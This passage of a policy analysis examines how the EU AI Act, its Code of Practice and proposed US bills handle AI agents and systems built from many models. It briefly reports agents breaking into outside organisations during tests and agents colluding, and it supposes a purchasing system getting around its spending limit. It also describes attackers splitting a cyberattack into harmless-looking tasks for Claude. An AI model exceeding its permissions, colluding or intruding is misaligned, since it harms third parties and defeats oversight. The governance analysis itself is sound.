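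The European Commission sees no need for a separate category of agents. According to its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the Act's rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it considers designating the model under the criteria in Annex XIII. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could therefore face the Act's heavier duties because of what it can do with tools. The designation would still apply to a single model. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

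### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act says in general terms that providers must evaluate systemic-risk models. The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted with comments from providers and others. Providers that sign the Code commit to following it, and the rest must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

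According to its introduction, the chapter applies to providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems". But it also says that risk assessment should include the system around the model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it. The main commitments relevant to assembled systems are:

| Subject | What the model's provider must do |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use state-of-the-art methods, such as adapting scaffolds, tools and computing time, and at least match what relevant malicious users could achieve |
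| Conditions of use | Match the expected use, for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools |
| Unexpected abilities | Include open-ended tests that look for emergent properties |
| Tools | Consider tool use, and access to tools that include other AI models, as possible sources of risk |
| Other models | Consider collusion, poor coordination, conflict and other interactions as possible sources of risk |
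| Monitoring after release | Monitor the model inside any AI systems that the provider itself offers or uses |
| Later changes | Update the risk report if new tools, more computing time or new integrations materially undermine its conclusions |

Under the second row, the provider must consider only the integrations it plans or is considering for its own model, and those that others currently use for similar models. The latter count only if the provider knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

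Within that limit, the commitments deal well with unsuitable scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning. If customers will use the model with such an adapter, testing only the standard setup would not match the expected use. The Code also counts versions with different tools as versions of the same model, so a provider cannot avoid having to match the expected use by testing a version without tools.

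The Code's commitments on interaction between agents are weaker. A provider must consider whether its model might collude with others, but the Code does not specify any test that runs several agents together. The rule that tests match the expected use should mean that a provider selling a product that runs teams of agents has to test teams. That rule is harder to apply to a group that forms unexpectedly, as in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, although a provider could discover one through open-ended testing. The Code lists protocols and monitoring tools for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" only as examples of precautions that a provider might choose.

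Providers can also skip the outside evaluation that the Code normally requires if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. These last two conditions matter for assembled systems because two models with equal scores may have different strengths. As the calculation with systems A and B showed, a component can supply the one ability that another lacks without being more capable overall.

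### Twenty narrow models that spend money

Suppose a manufacturer buys models from twenty makers, each trained for a single task such as reading invoices, forecasting demand, or estimating delivery times. The manufacturer connects them with a scheduling model and a search program that together plan purchases over several months. The system can spend up to €50,000 a month without approval.

Each model took 10^22 operations to train, a thousandth of the threshold for systemic risk. The threshold applies to each model separately, but even together, twenty such models took 2 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. Training compute also doesn't reflect how often a system calls its models, and MAKER's reliability came from repeated calls.

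The twenty makers have no duties as providers of general-purpose models, because none of their models is general. A maker that sells its model as a finished product with an interface is the provider of an AI system, but its duties concern that product. It does not have to find out what happens when a customer connects the product to nineteen others.

The manufacturer is the provider of the assembled system and also its deployer, because it uses the system itself. It must avoid the prohibited practices. If the system writes to suppliers' staff, the transparency rules may apply, and data protection law covers any personal data in the invoices. Spending money does not in itself make a system high-risk. In Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents, one that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness.

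The answer changes with the use of the system and with the type of model that does the planning.

| Version of the system | Who has duties | Must anyone test for dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty narrow models that buy supplies | The manufacturer, under the basic system rules | No |
| The same system also judges people's creditworthiness | The manufacturer, under the high-risk rules as well | Only as far as the risks of that use require |
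| A small general-purpose model does the planning | The manufacturer, and the planner's provider for documentation | No, unless the Commission designates the planner |
| A systemic-risk model does the planning | The manufacturer, and the planner's provider for full evaluations | Yes, but the provider tests the planner in the uses it expects |

In the first version, the manufacturer could legally start the system without finding out whether it can open accounts, rent servers or get around its spending limit. The high-risk rules would help somewhat, because they would require the manufacturer to manage risks from the system's intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A careful risk analysis might include unauthorised purchases. But a system can pass every test of how fairly it judges borrowers even if no one has measured how well it plans. According to the Commission, the high-risk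 requirements will not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Even the last version does not guarantee an end-to-end test. The planner's provider must keep a description of how AI systems integrate its model, but only as far as it knows, and it may never learn that the manufacturer has connected the model to nineteen others.

Designation would not solve the problem in the first version, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Commission might argue that the whole assembly is one such model, but that would be difficult for a purchasing system, which does one kind of work, and Nannini and colleagues classify agents as systems. The argument might be easier to make about Fugu. In its launch announcement, Sakana AI called Fugu "itself a language model" and also described it as a multi-agent system delivered as a single foundation model.

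### Whether the existing rules are enough

The Commission's argument that the existing rules suffice is strongest on whether they cover agents. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Lawmakers kept that definition technology-neutral so that they would not have to revise it whenever designs changed. Other EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability also apply to agents. On this view, regulation should depend on what a system does and whom it affects, not on how many models it contains.

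This shows that the Act covers the twenty-model system, but not that anyone has to test it adequately. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That list would be a good starting point for a closure calculation, but most systems that are not high-risk could operate without one.

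Model developers can argue that duties about dangerous capabilities should stay with models. A developer controls the training, can remove safeguards for a test and has specialist staff, but it cannot anticipate every scaffold that thousands of customers will write. If the duties moved to systems, any small company that connected two models might need an evaluation like those in the Code, where at least 20 business days is described as appropriate for most evaluations. The experts who led the drafting also wanted narrow duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to focus on risks specific to the most advanced ones.

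This is a good argument against applying the Code to every assembled system. It is a less convincing reason to have no test at all when no component is a systemic-risk model, since the developer's expertise is then no help. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), by two researchers at the AI governance organisation The Future Society, argues that the Act covers agents in principle but falls short in practice. Only model providers must address the risk that someone will misuse an agent, for instance for cyberattacks, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties.

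Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that the duties on model providers are vague. Providers do not know how much they must do to foresee how their models will be integrated into agents. The Code also does not explain how to reduce risks that arise between agents when no single output is harmful, or whether model providers are responsible for those risks. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to issue guidance. This guidance could settle these questions for systemic-risk models, but it could not give the manufacturer a duty that the Act does not contain.

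Incident reporting has a similar weakness. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised draft guidelines for reporting serious incidents for assuming that a single system would be at fault. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any explicit agreement. In another example, attackers divided a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks for Claude, so that no single task revealed their purpose.

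Osmond and Jego argue that the division between provider and deployer also fails when a customer turns another company's open model into an agent, and they find no clear rule for who is then liable. Responsibility for the twenty-model system is fairly clear, since one company assembled it and uses it. The larger problem is that this company's duties do not include the relevant test.

Lawmakers could close the gap by basing a testing duty on permissions. A company might have to run an end-to-end test before letting a system spend money, create accounts or start new computing jobs without approval. This duty would apply to the manufacturer whatever models it used, and would exclude most chatbots. It would also cover some simple purchasing software, so lawmakers would need a spending limit or an exemption for programs that follow a fixed plan.

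### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

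The AI Office can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can demand access to the model, including source code, if a provider's information is insufficient or the Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. This power would not help the Office examine the manufacturer's twenty narrow models.

In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their agents broke into outside organisations during tests. It had decided that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered issues such as security, external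 evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. She did not mention interaction between agents, which was central to the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

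The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Code partly supports this reading, because its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot remove an exemption set by the Act. An investigation could clarify whether developers must look for connections between agents during tests. It would not settle how the Act applies to the twenty-model system, because both companies' agents were built on general models.

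### American controls and bills

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to particular models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that the Trump administration had shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let the company start re-releasing it to a limited group of approved organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Fable 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview.

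Sakana AI describes the restrictions on Anthropic's models as export controls, and that month it advertised Fugu-Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This overstates the protection, because although Fugu can route around a provider that withdraws access, its pool still included American models that the US government could restrict. Sakana AI's claim to match the performance of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because it compared its own results with scores that Anthropic had reported.

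Still, the marketing points to a real limit of such controls. If a combination of permitted models can do what a restricted model does, restricting that model will not keep people from getting the same capability. The authorities would have to test the combination to find out what it can do, as they would under the EU's rules.

The main bills in the US Congress also focus on models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced AI and block dangerous models.

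| Proposal | Main duty or power | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Advanced models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Companies that develop the models |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and transparency reports, in the version introduced in July | Large companies that develop frontier models |

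The details of the FRONTIER Act come from the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's sponsors have since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three. The July version generally left the deployment and use of AI to the states, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

The bills place most duties on companies, but whether a company has them depends on its models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors applied only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million. The manufacturer with twenty narrow models would probably fall outside that draft even if it earned far more, because it has not developed a frontier model.
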